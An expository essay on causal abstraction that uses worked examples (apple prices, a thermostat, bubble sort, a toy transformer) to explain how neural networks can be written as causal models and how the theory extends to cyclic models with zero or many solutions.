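# Extending Causal Abstraction to Neural Networks and Cyclic Models

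## Causal models and the classical theory of abstraction

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model faithfully describes the same system as a more detailed one. Engineers can reason correctly about a litre of gas from its temperature and pressure, without tracking its roughly 10²² molecules. A political scientist may explain an election by the behaviour of groups rather than individual voters. In both cases, the simpler model can soundly replace the detailed one only if it correctly predicts the effects of changing the system, such as heating the gas or airing another advertisement.

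Researchers in causal inference developed the classical theory in 2017 and 2018. It is now also used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. There, the network is the detailed model and the algorithm is the simple one. Networks usually spread a concept over many neurons, which the classical theory handles badly, so *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) extends it. The extension starts from the classical definitions, which can be illustrated with three variables.

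### A model with three variables

A shopper puts two bags of apples on a counter. Let A be the weight of the first bag and B the weight of the second, each a whole number of kilograms from 0 to 5, and let P be the price in whole euros. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that gives the variable its value from the values of the other variables. In this case the mechanisms are:

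- A = 1
- B = 2
- P = 3(A + B)

The equations have a direction. Changing the weights changes the price, but altering the price tag leaves the apples as they were.

A total setting gives one value to every variable, for example (A, B, P) = (1, 2, 9) or (4, 0, 7). A solution is a total setting that satisfies all the mechanisms, so (1, 2, 9) is a solution and (4, 0, 7) is not. Most of the classical literature adds background variables with a probability distribution over them, so that a model yields a distribution of outcomes. Geiger and colleagues leave probability out because they have deterministic networks in mind, and the apple model has no probabilities either.

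One variable is a parent of another if changing its value, with everything else held fixed, can change the output of the other's mechanism. Here A and B are the parents of P. A model is acyclic if no path from parent to child leads back to its starting point.

A finite acyclic model always has exactly one solution. At least one variable has no parents, because otherwise stepping back from parent to parent would eventually revisit one of the finitely many variables, which would make a cycle. The mechanism of a parentless variable is a constant, so the variable has only one possible value. By the same reasoning, some remaining variable has all its parents among those that already have values, and its mechanism returns exactly one value. Continuing in causal order gives a total setting that satisfies every mechanism. This solution is unique because each step allows only one value. In the apple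 model, the order is A, B, P (or B, A, P) and the solution is (1, 2, 9).

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Fixing A at 4 turns "A = 1" into "A = 4", and the solution becomes (4, 2, 18). Fixing P at 5 gives (1, 2, 5), where the weights are unchanged because P is not a parent of either. A soft intervention replaces a mechanism with another function that doesn't depend on the old one. If the shop changes its tariff to "P = 2(A + B) + 1", the solution is (1, 2, 7). A hard intervention cannot create a cycle because it only cuts a variable off from its parents, but a soft intervention can, for instance by making A depend on P. The argument for a single solution then no longer applies.

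### Two maps and two routes

Suppose the shopkeeper cares only about the total weight. A simpler model has two variables, W for the total weight (0 to 10) and Q for the price, with mechanisms W = 3 and Q = 3W. Comparing this high-level model with the low-level one takes two maps. The first, τ(a, b, p) = (a + b, p), translates low-level total settings into high-level ones by adding up the bags' weights. The second, ω, translates interventions. It sends "fix A at a and B at b" to "fix W at a + b" and "fix P at p" to "fix Q at p", and it sends the combination of the two to "fix W at a + b and Q at p".

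The theory requires two routes to end in the same place. On one route, intervene on the low-level model, solve it, and translate the solution with τ. On the other, translate the intervention with ω, apply it to the high-level model, and solve that. In symbols, for every allowed intervention i on the low-level model M, with M* as the high-level model,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(M^*_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

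where M with the subscript i is the model after the intervention. The apple models pass:

| Low-level intervention | Low-level solution (A, B, P) | Translated by τ | High-level intervention | High-level solution (W, Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 2, 9) | (3, 9) | none | (3, 9) |
| A = 4, B = 1 | (4, 1, 15) | (5, 15) | W = 5 | (5, 15) |
| P = 5 | (1, 2, 5) | (3, 5) | Q = 5 | (3, 5) |
| A = 4, B = 1, P = 5 | (4, 1, 5) | (5, 5) | W = 5, Q = 5 | (5, 5) |

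A pair of maps with this property is called an exact transformation. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues introduced the notion in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) for probabilistic models, where the two routes must arrive at the same distribution. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) still builds on the definition in nearly its original form.

Rubenstein and colleagues also require ω to be surjective, meaning that every allowed high-level intervention is the translation of some low-level one, and to preserve order. One intervention lies below another if the second fixes every variable the first does, to the same values, and possibly others.

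The apple models show why order matters. Suppose someone extends ω to interventions on a single bag and maps "A = 4" to "W = 6". Fixing A at 4 gives (4, 2, 18), which translates to (6, 18), the same result as fixing W at 6, so the match looks fine. But ω maps "A = 4, B = 1" to "W = 5". At the low level, "A = 4, B = 1" only adds an action to "A = 4", while at the high level W = 5 contradicts W = 6. Order preservation rules out such matches. It also ensures that doing nothing to the detailed model corresponds to doing nothing to the simple one, since the empty intervention lies below all the others.

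The sum works as a variable only because both bags have the same price per kilogram. If the second bag held a more expensive variety, with P = 3A + 5B, then (4, 1) would cost 17 euros and (1, 4) would cost 23, though both weigh 5 kilograms. No mechanism from W to Q could give both prices. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a medical case of the same mistake. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their diet experiments gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the disease, so two diets could raise the total equally while one raised the risk and the other lowered it. Similarly, *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) merges grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein into a calorie count, 4C + 9F + 4P, in an example about body mass index. This is valid only if the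 three affect body mass through calories alone.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version for averages. There are n causes x₁, …, xₙ and m effects z₁, …, zₘ, and each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. Suppose each cause's weights across the m effects add up to the same number c. Leaving the noise aside, the effects sum to c(x₁ + … + xₙ), so their average is cn/m times the average cause, and the two averages form a causal model. The paper mistakenly prints the factor as c/m. With two bags, one price and c = 3, the average bag weighs 1.5 kilograms and the price is 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9 euros, but the printed factor would give 4.5.

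### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argued in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformation is far too permissive. Suppose two unrelated models involve no randomness and allow no intervention except doing nothing. A map τ that sends every state of one model to the single solution of the other makes the second an exact transformation of the first, and a similar map works in the opposite direction. Their first fix, uniform transformation, requires the relation to hold for every probability distribution over the low-level background variables.

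ω can still be chosen freely, and this choice can hide real differences between models. In one of their examples, X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, while the two variables have separate causes in the second. If the first model allows only interventions on X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value, then each model counts as a uniform transformation of the other, although X₁ causes X₂ only in the first.

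Beckers and Halpern let τ determine ω. Their rule takes all low-level total settings compatible with an intervention and translates them with τ. If the result is exactly the set of high-level total settings compatible with some high-level intervention, that intervention is the translation. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no translation. For example, fixing the bags at 4 and 1 gives W = 5 in every compatible setting, so it translates to "W = 5". Fixing only A at 4 allows W to be anything from 4 to 9, which matches no high-level intervention, so it has no translation. A τ-abstraction is a uniform transformation whose ω comes from this rule and whose τ reaches every high-level total setting.

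A strong τ-abstraction also includes every low-level intervention that the rule can translate, and the translations must cover every possible high-level intervention. This is a demanding standard. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity, height and mass at the low level, and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. Fixing the mass alone still allows every combination of energies, so the rule translates it to "do nothing". But changing the mass of a moving object changes its energy, so the abstraction holds only if one forbids interventions on mass alone.

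The averaging theorem has the same problem. Its variables range over all real numbers, so fixing one of several causes leaves their average free to take any value. Beckers and Halpern state that their rule gives no translation in that case, but by their own definition it gives "do nothing", which is wrong. The apple model avoids the problem only because a bag can weigh at most 5 kilograms. Geiger and colleagues avoid it by defining ω only for interventions that fix a whole group of merged variables.

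Constructive abstraction is the strictest notion in Beckers and Halpern's series. It is a strong τ-abstraction in which the low-level variables are divided into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, with possibly some left over to ignore, and each high-level variable's value depends only on its own group. The apple models meet this definition, with groups {A, B} and {P}. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) check step by step that an election with 99 voters and two advertisements meets it too. Three groups of 33 voters become three vote counts, and the total becomes a yes-or-no variable for whether more than 49 voted in favour.

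Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice, and conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. But constructive abstraction requires each high-level variable to depend on a separate group of low-level variables. This excludes the energy example, where kinetic and potential energy are sensible high-level variables but both depend on mass. Geiger and colleagues regard such overlap as typical in neural networks.

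### Whether the classical theory allowed cycles

Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, lists acyclicity among the assumptions that existing proposals share, with Rubenstein and colleagues' proposal as the only exception. Xia and Bareinboim also confine their theory to acyclic models. They allow a group of variables to be merged only if no causal path leaves the group and returns to it, because merging would otherwise create a cycle.

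The classical theory had room for cyclic models from the beginning, provided that every allowed intervention left exactly one solution. Beckers and Halpern define abstraction for acyclic models, but a footnote explains that they do so "only to simplify the exposition" and that their definitions and results apply unchanged to models whose equations have a unique solution. Rubenstein and colleagues derive cyclic models that describe the state a process settles into when its variables keep influencing one another over time. Geiger and colleagues drop the requirement of a unique solution.

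### What the classical setting guarantees

Five guarantees make the classical theory convenient to work with.

1. Every hard intervention on an acyclic model leaves exactly one solution. So does every soft intervention that keeps the model acyclic.
2. Interventions on different variables can come in any order, and a second intervention on the same variable overwrites the first. Fixing A at 4 and then at 1 is the same as fixing it at 1. Soft interventions behave alike, because the new mechanism does not depend on the one it replaces.
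3. The map on states fixes the map on interventions. Once τ is given, Beckers and Halpern's rule leaves no freedom in ω, although the two routes may still disagree.
4. Exact transformations can be chained. If a second model is an exact transformation of a first, and a third of the second, then applying the two τ maps in turn, and likewise the two ω maps, makes the third an exact transformation of the first.
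5. A variable in an acyclic model can be removed by substituting its equation wherever it occurs, as long as no allowed intervention touches it. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers x₁ and x₂. Its last step is Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃), where Y₁ is x₁ − x₂ or zero, whichever is larger, Y₂ is the same with the inputs swapped, and Y₃ = x₁ + x₂. Removing Y₃ gives Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + x₁ + x₂), and every intervention on the remaining variables has the same effect as before.

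## Writing a neural network as a causal model

The small network that finds the larger of two numbers is already a causal model. Its variables are Y₁, Y₂, Y₃, Z and the two inputs, and its mechanisms contain the weights (1, −1 and ½). Any trained network with fixed weights can be written as a causal model in the same way. In a feed-forward network, where signals only pass forward from one layer to the next, each neuron's activation is a variable. Its mechanism multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function.

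The result is a causal model of a computation only. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) cautions that the encoding gives meaning to interventions on the network but does not imply that the network has learned what causes what in the world.

### Inputs as constants to overwrite

Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand that takes four shapes, arranged in two pairs, and should answer "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. It has 26 variables: 8 input neurons, two hidden layers of 8 neurons each, and 2 output neurons. They write that it has 24 hidden neurons, but their equations define 16. Two input neurons encode each shape. A square, for instance, is (−0.812, 0.456).

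Every variable in a causal model needs a mechanism, so Geiger and colleagues give each input neuron the constant 0. To run the network on an example, they replace the eight constants with the example's values through a hard intervention. The zeros are placeholders, and since the pair (0, 0) encodes none of the shapes, the model's solution without an intervention has no use. Many papers, including *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), instead treat the input as a background variable outside the mechanisms. Both conventions give the same runs, but under Geiger and colleagues' convention, running the network on given shapes while holding a neuron at 2 is a single hard intervention.

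The weights of a neural network determine its causal graph, and a weight of zero means no arrow. In the shapes network, the first neuron of the first hidden layer has only two of the eight inputs as parents. Four neurons in the second hidden layer have only zero incoming weights, so they have no parents and always output 0.

Familiar experiments on networks then fall into the classical categories of intervention. Switching a neuron off is a hard intervention. Copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another is also a hard intervention, because the copied number is a constant in the second run. Replacing the computation of a group of neurons with a different function or editing a weight is a soft intervention.

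### A transformer with two layers and three positions

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer adds to that vector the output of attention, which draws on the vectors at the same position and earlier ones, and the output of an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) treats this architecture as a causal model, under the motto "the compute graph is the causal graph".

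Take two layers and three positions. Write t for the position (1, 2 or 3) and l for the layer (1 or 2).

| Variable | Number | Mechanism | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xₜ, the token | 3 | a constant, overwritten to run the model | none |
| R⁰ₜ, the starting vector | 3 | look up the vector for the token | Xₜ |
| Aˡₜ, attention output | 6 | weighted mix of vectors up to position t | Rˡ⁻¹ at positions 1 to t |
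| Mˡₜ, MLP output | 6 | small feed-forward network | Rˡ⁻¹ₜ, Aˡₜ |
| Rˡₜ, running sum | 6 | Rˡ⁻¹ₜ + Aˡₜ + Mˡₜ | Rˡ⁻¹ₜ, Aˡₜ, Mˡₜ |
| Yₜ, scores for the next token | 3 | read the scores off the last vector | R²ₜ |

This causal model has 27 variables and 48 arrows. In some transformers, the MLP takes only the previous vector as input, as in McGrath and colleagues' equations, so there are no arrows from A to M. With L layers and n positions, there are 3n(L + 1) variables. The language model they studied has 32 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives 9,900 variables even at this coarse level.

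Only attention has arrows between positions, and they never run from a later position to an earlier one. A²₃ has three parents, R¹₁, R¹₂ and R¹₃, while A²₁ has only R¹₁. The third token therefore cannot affect Y₁ or Y₂, but the first token can affect Y₃, for example along X₁ → R⁰₁ → A¹₃ → R¹₃ → R²₃ → Y₃. The graph has no cycles because its arrows run only from earlier layers to later ones, or within a layer from A to M to R.

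The arrow from Rˡ⁻¹ₜ straight to Rˡₜ is the residual connection, which carries the old vector past the layer so that the layer only adds to it. Setting A¹₃ to zero therefore removes one term from a sum, and the third position still receives information about its own token. Everything downstream is then computed from what remains, and the resulting changes can be large. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer with the values it takes on other prompts, and measured the score of the model's preferred next token. A later attention layer often added more to that score than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the score lowered it less. At middle layers the two effects offset about 70% of the loss. The researchers replaced only one mechanism, and the later mechanisms computed the same functions as before on different inputs.

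### The choice of grain

The table uses one variable for each vector. A variable could also represent a single number in the vector or a group of numbers. This choice doesn't change what the network computes, but it determines which parts an intervention can change separately.

Fixing the whole vector R¹₃ replaces everything that layer 2 receives from the third position. X₃ then has no influence on Y₃, though X₁ and X₂ still do, through attention in layer 2. Fixing R¹₁ leaves some of X₁'s influence in place, because positions 2 and 3 have already received information from R⁰₁ in layer 1. Interventions on whole vectors are useful for showing where and when some information is present, but they cannot change one piece of information in a vector and leave the rest.

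A finer model has a separate variable for each attention head. The output of an attention layer is the sum of contributions from several heads, each with its own weights on the positions it draws from. With separate variables, one can block a single route between positions. If the toy model has two heads per layer, its six A variables become twelve.

A single neuron, usually one inside an MLP, is a finer unit still. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes such a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the running sum, so fixing the neuron at zero removes exactly that contribution. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies both larger units and single neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Swapping parts of the vector at the last token position showed that the model combines the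 two terms of a question such as "what month is six months after August?" in the MLP of layer 18. The paper also found that 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that MLP, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums alike.

The size of a circuit can depend on which numbers are treated as neurons. Some papers use an MLP's inner activations, and others use the coordinates of its output vector. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) compares the two on sentences where the verb must agree with its subject. It measures how many variables must keep their actual values, with the rest fixed at their averages, for the model to still prefer the correct verb form. This took about a hundredth as many inner activations as output coordinates. The paper attributes the difference to the non-linear function, which acts on each inner activation separately,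 whereas nothing in the architecture singles out the output coordinates.

The same neuron at two positions counts as two variables. Their mechanisms share weights, so editing a weight is a soft intervention on every position, whereas an activation can be set at just one position.

A causal model with finer-grained variables allows every intervention that a coarser one does, since fixing a vector is the same as fixing all its coordinates. But it also leaves more sets of variables to search. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) notes that one can try n neurons one by one, but n neurons have 2ⁿ subsets. The MLP that Feucht and colleagues examined has roughly 14,000 neurons, so the number of subsets has more than 4,000 digits. McGrath and colleagues used whole layers instead, and acknowledged that this was probably too coarse.

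### Inputs of any length and networks that run over time

A causal model has a fixed set of variables, but a prompt can have any number of tokens. In the toy transformer, a fourth token adds nine variables. One solution is to define a separate model for each prompt length. If tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, each model contains the models for shorter prompts unchanged, and their variables take the same values in it.

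The other solution is a single model with infinitely many variables. Geiger and colleagues build one for bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly passing over it and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Each variable has an extra value meaning "blank". A list of five numbers sets the first five inputs and leaves the others blank, and a mechanism that receives a blank where it needs a number outputs a blank. A transformer could have infinitely many positions in the same way.

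Geiger and colleagues state that every acyclic model has a single solution, but this can fail when a model has infinitely many variables. The step-by-step argument for the claim needs a variable to start from, and an infinite model may not have one. For example, if each variable in an endless row copies the next, the model has no cycle, but any row of identical values is a solution. Bubble sort and transformers avoid this problem because each variable has only finitely many ancestors, so one can compute any value in finitely many steps.

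A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step to a new input and to its previous state. Suppose the state is a single number, and each new state is half the old one plus the input. With a starting state of 0 and an input of 3 at every step, the states are 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on. The unrolled causal model has a separate variable for the state at each step, H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, and each is a parent of the next. This model has no cycles, and one can intervene on step 2 alone.

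The folded version has one variable, H, with the mechanism H = ½H + X. H is its own parent, so the model is cyclic. For X = 3 the only solution is 6, the value that the unrolled states approach. The folded model describes the state the network settles into but leaves out how it gets there. With other weights, such a model can have no solution or many.

Another way of folding keeps the steps. In the bubble sort model, each pass produces a new row of variables. Geiger and colleagues merge all the variables for a given place in the list into one, whose value is the sequence of entries in that place across all passes. These merged variables depend on one another in both directions, so the model is cyclic even though the original was not. For the recurrent network, the merged variable would have the value (3, 4.5, 5.25, …), and replacing this sequence with its limit gives 6 again.

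### No chance and no hidden variables

In most causal models of the world, probability represents whatever the modeller has not measured. A frozen network has no unmeasured factors, because the input and the intervention determine every activation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* describes the state of the model as a vector of values that becomes random only if someone draws the inputs or interventions at random. The probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next tokens are also determined in this way. The list of probabilities is the value of an output variable, and the random draw of a token comes afterwards. For networks that use noise internally, such as the diffusion models that generate images, McGrath and colleagues suggest adding the noise as further input variables.

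Much of the work in ordinary causal inference is figuring out which variables affect which from limited data. A neuroscientist records only a small fraction of a brain's cells, and stimulating one region tends to disturb its neighbours. A central bank can set an interest rate, but it cannot set inflation directly or run the same year twice. In a neural network, a researcher can read every variable at once, set any of them to an exact value, and repeat the run as often as needed. Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about a network's internals should meet an unusually strict standard, because researchers can always run experiments that might refute them.

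### When the given variables are the wrong ones

McGrath and colleagues also describe a drawback. The causal model of a network is completely known, but its variables have no obvious meaning apart from the inputs and outputs. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things instead of each standing for one concept, as many researchers had first hoped. Its standard example was a neuron in an image model that fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars.

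Newer work suggests that individual neurons are easier to interpret than they seemed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a self-described working hypothesis, estimates that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. It also suggests that researchers misread the classic examples of neurons with several jobs in image models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, agree that most neurons have a single dominant role, though they find some that have several. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the running sum and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons responds to two very different topics, the password-cracking program John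 the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" for both.

So the claim that MLP neurons are hopelessly mixed looks too strong for current language models, but the difficulty for causal abstraction remains. Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and the sum in Feucht and colleagues' experiment is spread over 28 of them. The architecture does not single out the coordinates of the running sums, and although some trained networks have a few coordinates with outlying values, this gives little reason to expect one concept per coordinate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, distinguish three hypotheses about where a concept can be: in particular neurons, in a linear subspace (a direction or plane that may cut across many neurons), or in some curved region. Classical constructive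 abstraction assigns a separate group of neurons to each high-level variable, so it fits only the first hypothesis.

Suppose a network needs two quantities, c and d, and two neurons hold c + d and c − d. Neither neuron holds c or d by itself, but later layers can recover c as half the neurons' sum and d as half their difference. When c = 3 and d = 1, for example, the neurons hold 4 and 2. Two neurons are enough to store c and d separately, so the mixing doesn't come from a shortage of neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists storage along directions that don't line up with individual neurons as one of several ways neurons can mix quantities without such a shortage.

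Suppose we want to know what the network would do if c were 5. For this input, d is 1, so the neurons should hold 6 and 4. Fixing only the first neuron at 6 leaves them at 6 and 2, which means c = 4 and d = 2, so c is wrong and d has changed. Fixing both at 6 and 4 gives the right answer for this input, but it also fixes d at 1, even on an input where d should be 7. No hard intervention on these two neurons can set c while letting the network compute d. A soft intervention can do this only if the new mechanisms contain a copy of the old computation of d. The experimenter needs an operation that takes whatever the old mechanisms produce, keeps the value of d, and sets c to 5.

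## Cyclic models and their solutions

An operation that rewrites mechanisms can also create a cycle, so that two variables each depend on the other. The proof that every finite acyclic model has exactly one solution then fails, because there is no variable to start from. Geiger and colleagues keep the old definition of a solution and write Solve(M) for the set of all solutions of a model M. For a cyclic model, this set may be empty or have more than one member.

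### A thermostat and a latch

Their smallest example has two variables: X, a whole number from 0 to 9, and Y, which is true or false. X is 6 if Y is true and 0 otherwise. X could be the temperature of a room, and Y could be whether the heater is on.

Suppose that Y is true if X is at most 5, as with a thermostat, where X is the room's temperature and Y is whether the heater is on. If the heater is on, the room is at 6 degrees, so the heater should be off. If it is off, the room is at 0 degrees, so it should be on. None of the 20 total settings satisfies both mechanisms. If Y is instead true when X exceeds 5, then (6, true) and (0, false) are both solutions. This version works like a latch, which stays in its current position. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 leaves only (0, false), so a cyclic model can also have exactly one solution.

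| Y is true if | Suppose Y is true | Suppose Y is false | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X ≤ 5 | X = 6, so Y is false | X = 0, so Y is true | none |
| X > 5 | X = 6, so Y is true | X = 0, so Y is false | (6, true) and (0, false) |
| X > 7 | X = 6, so Y is false | X = 0, so Y is false | (0, false) |

A real thermostat with these rules works, and its heater goes on and off forever. An empty solution set means only that the system has no state it can rest in. If there are two solutions, the mechanisms alone do not determine which state the system rests in.

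### Comparing sets of solutions

For an exact transformation, applying τ to every solution of the low-level model after an intervention must now give exactly the set of high-level solutions after the corresponding intervention. If the low-level model has no solution, the high-level model must have none either. An earlier version of the theory, in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023), required agreement only for interventions that leave the low-level model with at least one solution, so the high-level model could have any set of solutions in the remaining cases.

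Two classical guarantees still hold in cyclic models. Hard interventions on different variables commute, because applying them only replaces mechanisms and does not require solving the model. Exact transformations compose, because one can apply the second τ to both sides of the first equation between sets.

The equation also implies that the high-level model never has more solutions than the low-level one, because τ sends each low-level solution to a single high-level setting. If the low-level model has exactly one solution under every allowed intervention, so does the high-level model. A feed-forward network has exactly one solution after any hard intervention, so an exact transformation of it that uses only hard interventions has exactly one solution under every allowed intervention, even if it contains cycles.

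### Loops that come from merging

Cyclic models matter because abstraction can turn an acyclic model into a cyclic one. For example, suppose we have the chain A = 1, B = A + 1 and C = 2B, and we merge A and C into one variable D, whose value is the pair (A, C). The mechanisms become D = (1, 2B) and B = 1 + the first entry of D, so B and D are now parents of each other.

The loop is harmless. The only solution is B = 2 and D = (1, 4), which matches the original values 1, 2 and 4. Fixing B at 5 gives D = (1, 10), and fixing D at (3, 7) gives B = 4, just as fixing A at 3 and C at 7 does in the chain. The graph has a cycle only because its arrows don't indicate which half of D the mechanism of B uses. Xia and Bareinboim rule out such merges, but Geiger and colleagues allow them and remark that abstraction generally creates cycles, even from acyclic models. A change of variables can also create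 cycles.

One can also remove cycles by merging variables, as in *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (Madaleno, Pereira and Markham, 2026), which summarizes a cyclic model with an acyclic one. An acyclic summary must put all the variables on a cycle into the same cluster, because a cycle split between clusters remains a cycle between those clusters. The most detailed acyclic summary therefore has one cluster for each set of variables that can all reach one another along the arrows.

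In their five-variable example, X₂, X₃ and X₄ form a loop, X₁ affects X₂, and X₂ affects X₅. Only four of the 52 ways to divide the variables into clusters give an acyclic summary. Putting X₁ and X₅ in one cluster and the loop in another gives a cyclic summary, because X₁ affects the loop and the loop affects X₅.

For a recurrent network, this kind of summary may be too coarse to be useful. If every unit of a recurrent layer can influence every other, directly or through other units, even the most detailed acyclic summary puts the whole layer in a single cluster. Explaining how the layer works would require a summary that keeps some of its cycles, which Madaleno and colleagues leave to future work. They also report that existing methods for learning summaries from data assume acyclic models at both levels.

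### From a process to its equilibrium

Cycles also arise, as in the folded recurrent network, when we move from modeling a process over time to modeling the state in which it settles. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, give the example of a market, where the price depends on the quantities people supply and demand, and these depend on the price. Over time there is no cycle, because today's price affects tomorrow's quantities. The cycle appears when the model drops the time indices. Rubenstein and colleagues mention a chemical reaction for which one models only the final ratios of reactants and products.

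Here is a small case with numbers. Two quantities start at 0, and at each step

- the new x is half the old y, plus 3
- the new y is half the old x

The pairs (x, y) are (3, 0), (3, 1.5), (3.75, 1.5), (3.75, 1.875) and so on, approaching (4, 2). The process is an acyclic model with infinitely many variables, one x and one y for each step. The equilibrium model has two variables, with x = ½y + 3 and y = ½x, and its only solution is (4, 2). The map τ takes each history of values to its limit.

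Fixing y at 4 in the equilibrium model gives x = 5 and corresponds to holding y at 4 at every step of the process. Changing y at step 10 alone has no lasting effect, so it corresponds to doing nothing in the equilibrium model, which therefore cannot represent experiments on a single moment. Geiger and colleagues define a hard intervention as one that fixes finitely many variables, but holding y at every step fixes infinitely many. Their definition needs to be broader to cover interventions on an equilibrium, including the one in their own bubble sort example.

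### Bubble sort as a worked example

The bubble sort model has one row of variables for each pass over the list. A pass starts by picking up the first entry. At each step it compares the carried value with the next entry, leaves the smaller of the two in the current cell of the new row and carries the larger one on. When the next cell is blank, it writes the carried value in the last cell. For the list (3, 1, 2):

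| Cell | Carried value | Next entry | Written in the new row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | blank | 3 |

The new row is (1, 2, 3). Another pass leaves it unchanged, which shows that the list is sorted.

The formulas printed in the paper contain errors. They use the same rule for the value left behind and the value carried on, and they leave the last cell blank. They also make each comparison depend on a carried value that itself depends on the comparison, which creates a cycle in a model that should have none. The paper then removes the comparisons and carried values to get a rule from row to row, but its printed rule turns (3, 1, 2) into a row that begins 1, 1, so the 3 is lost. In the correct rule, cell i of the new row holds the smaller of entry i + 1 and the largest of entries 1 to i, and the last cell holds the largest entry of all.

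Merging each list position's entries across all passes then gives the cyclic model. For example, the list (3, 2, 1) takes two passes to sort, becoming (2, 1, 3) and then (1, 2, 3). Leaving out the input row, the first merged variable has the value (2, 1, 1, …), the second (1, 2, 2, …) and the third (3, 3, 3, …). This model still has exactly one solution for each input list, because every entry depends only on earlier rows.

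Geiger and colleagues finally replace each sequence by the value on which it settles. This gives a model that takes the input list straight to the sorted list, and the cycle is gone. Elsewhere, though, they describe their bubble sort example as a cyclic model in which any sorted list is a solution. That fits a different equilibrium model, which has no input and only asks which rows a pass leaves unchanged. With two cells, its mechanisms are

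$$a = \min(a, b), \qquad b = \max(a, b)$$

Every pair (a, b) with a ≤ b is a solution, for example (1, 3) or (4, 4). Fixing a at 5 leaves the equation b = max(5, b), which holds for every b ≥ 5.

The two equations leave out the starting list. Bubble sort takes (3, 1) only to (1, 3). If we hold the first cell at 5 from the second row on, the second cell is first 3 and then 5, and the process ends at (5, 5). Under the same intervention, the equilibrium model also allows (5, 6), (5, 7) and infinitely many other pairs. So for any particular starting list, the equilibrium model is not an exact transformation of the process, because it allows infinitely many end states where the process has only one. The two agree if the starting list can be anything, for instance if each input variable copies itself. The equilibrium model then gives every state in which the process can end from some starting list.

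A further abstraction can restore a unique solution. Let S be true if the two cells are in order and false otherwise, give S the constant mechanism "true", and allow only interventions that fix both cells. Every solution of the two-cell model translates to S = true. Fixing the cells at (5, 3) makes S false, and so does the corresponding intervention on S. A model with one variable and one solution is therefore a constructive abstraction of a model with infinitely many solutions.

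### What a loop can break

Bongers and colleagues list the properties that make acyclic models convenient and show that cyclic models can lack every one. Their models include random background variables, but most of the failures can occur without randomness. If two variables copy each other, any shared value is a solution. If one of them also adds 1 to the value it copies, there is no solution.

Interventions can remove solutions and restore them. One of their examples, without the noise and the two variables that play no part in the loop, has the mechanisms

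- u = v + w
- v = −w
- w = u

The only solution is u = v = w = 0. Fixing v at 1 leaves u = 1 + w and w = u, which no numbers satisfy. Fixing w at 1 as well restores a solution, with u = 2. Fixing v at 0, the value it already had, leaves u = w and w = u, so u and w can be any number as long as they are equal. The original mechanism of v ruled out the nonzero solutions by cancelling w.

In an acyclic model, fixing a variable at its current value changes nothing, so experimenters can use this intervention to check their code. In a cyclic model, the same intervention can turn one solution into infinitely many. So, unlike an acyclic model, a cyclic model with exactly one solution is not guaranteed to have exactly one after a hard intervention.

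Removing a variable can also fail. Let X = 0 and Y = Y + X. The second equation holds only if X is 0, and then Y can be anything. Fixing X at 1 leaves the full model without a solution, but any model whose only variable is X has the solution X = 1 after that intervention, so no model of X alone can match the full one. The substitution that works in acyclic models fails here because the equation for Y restricts X and gives no value for Y to substitute.

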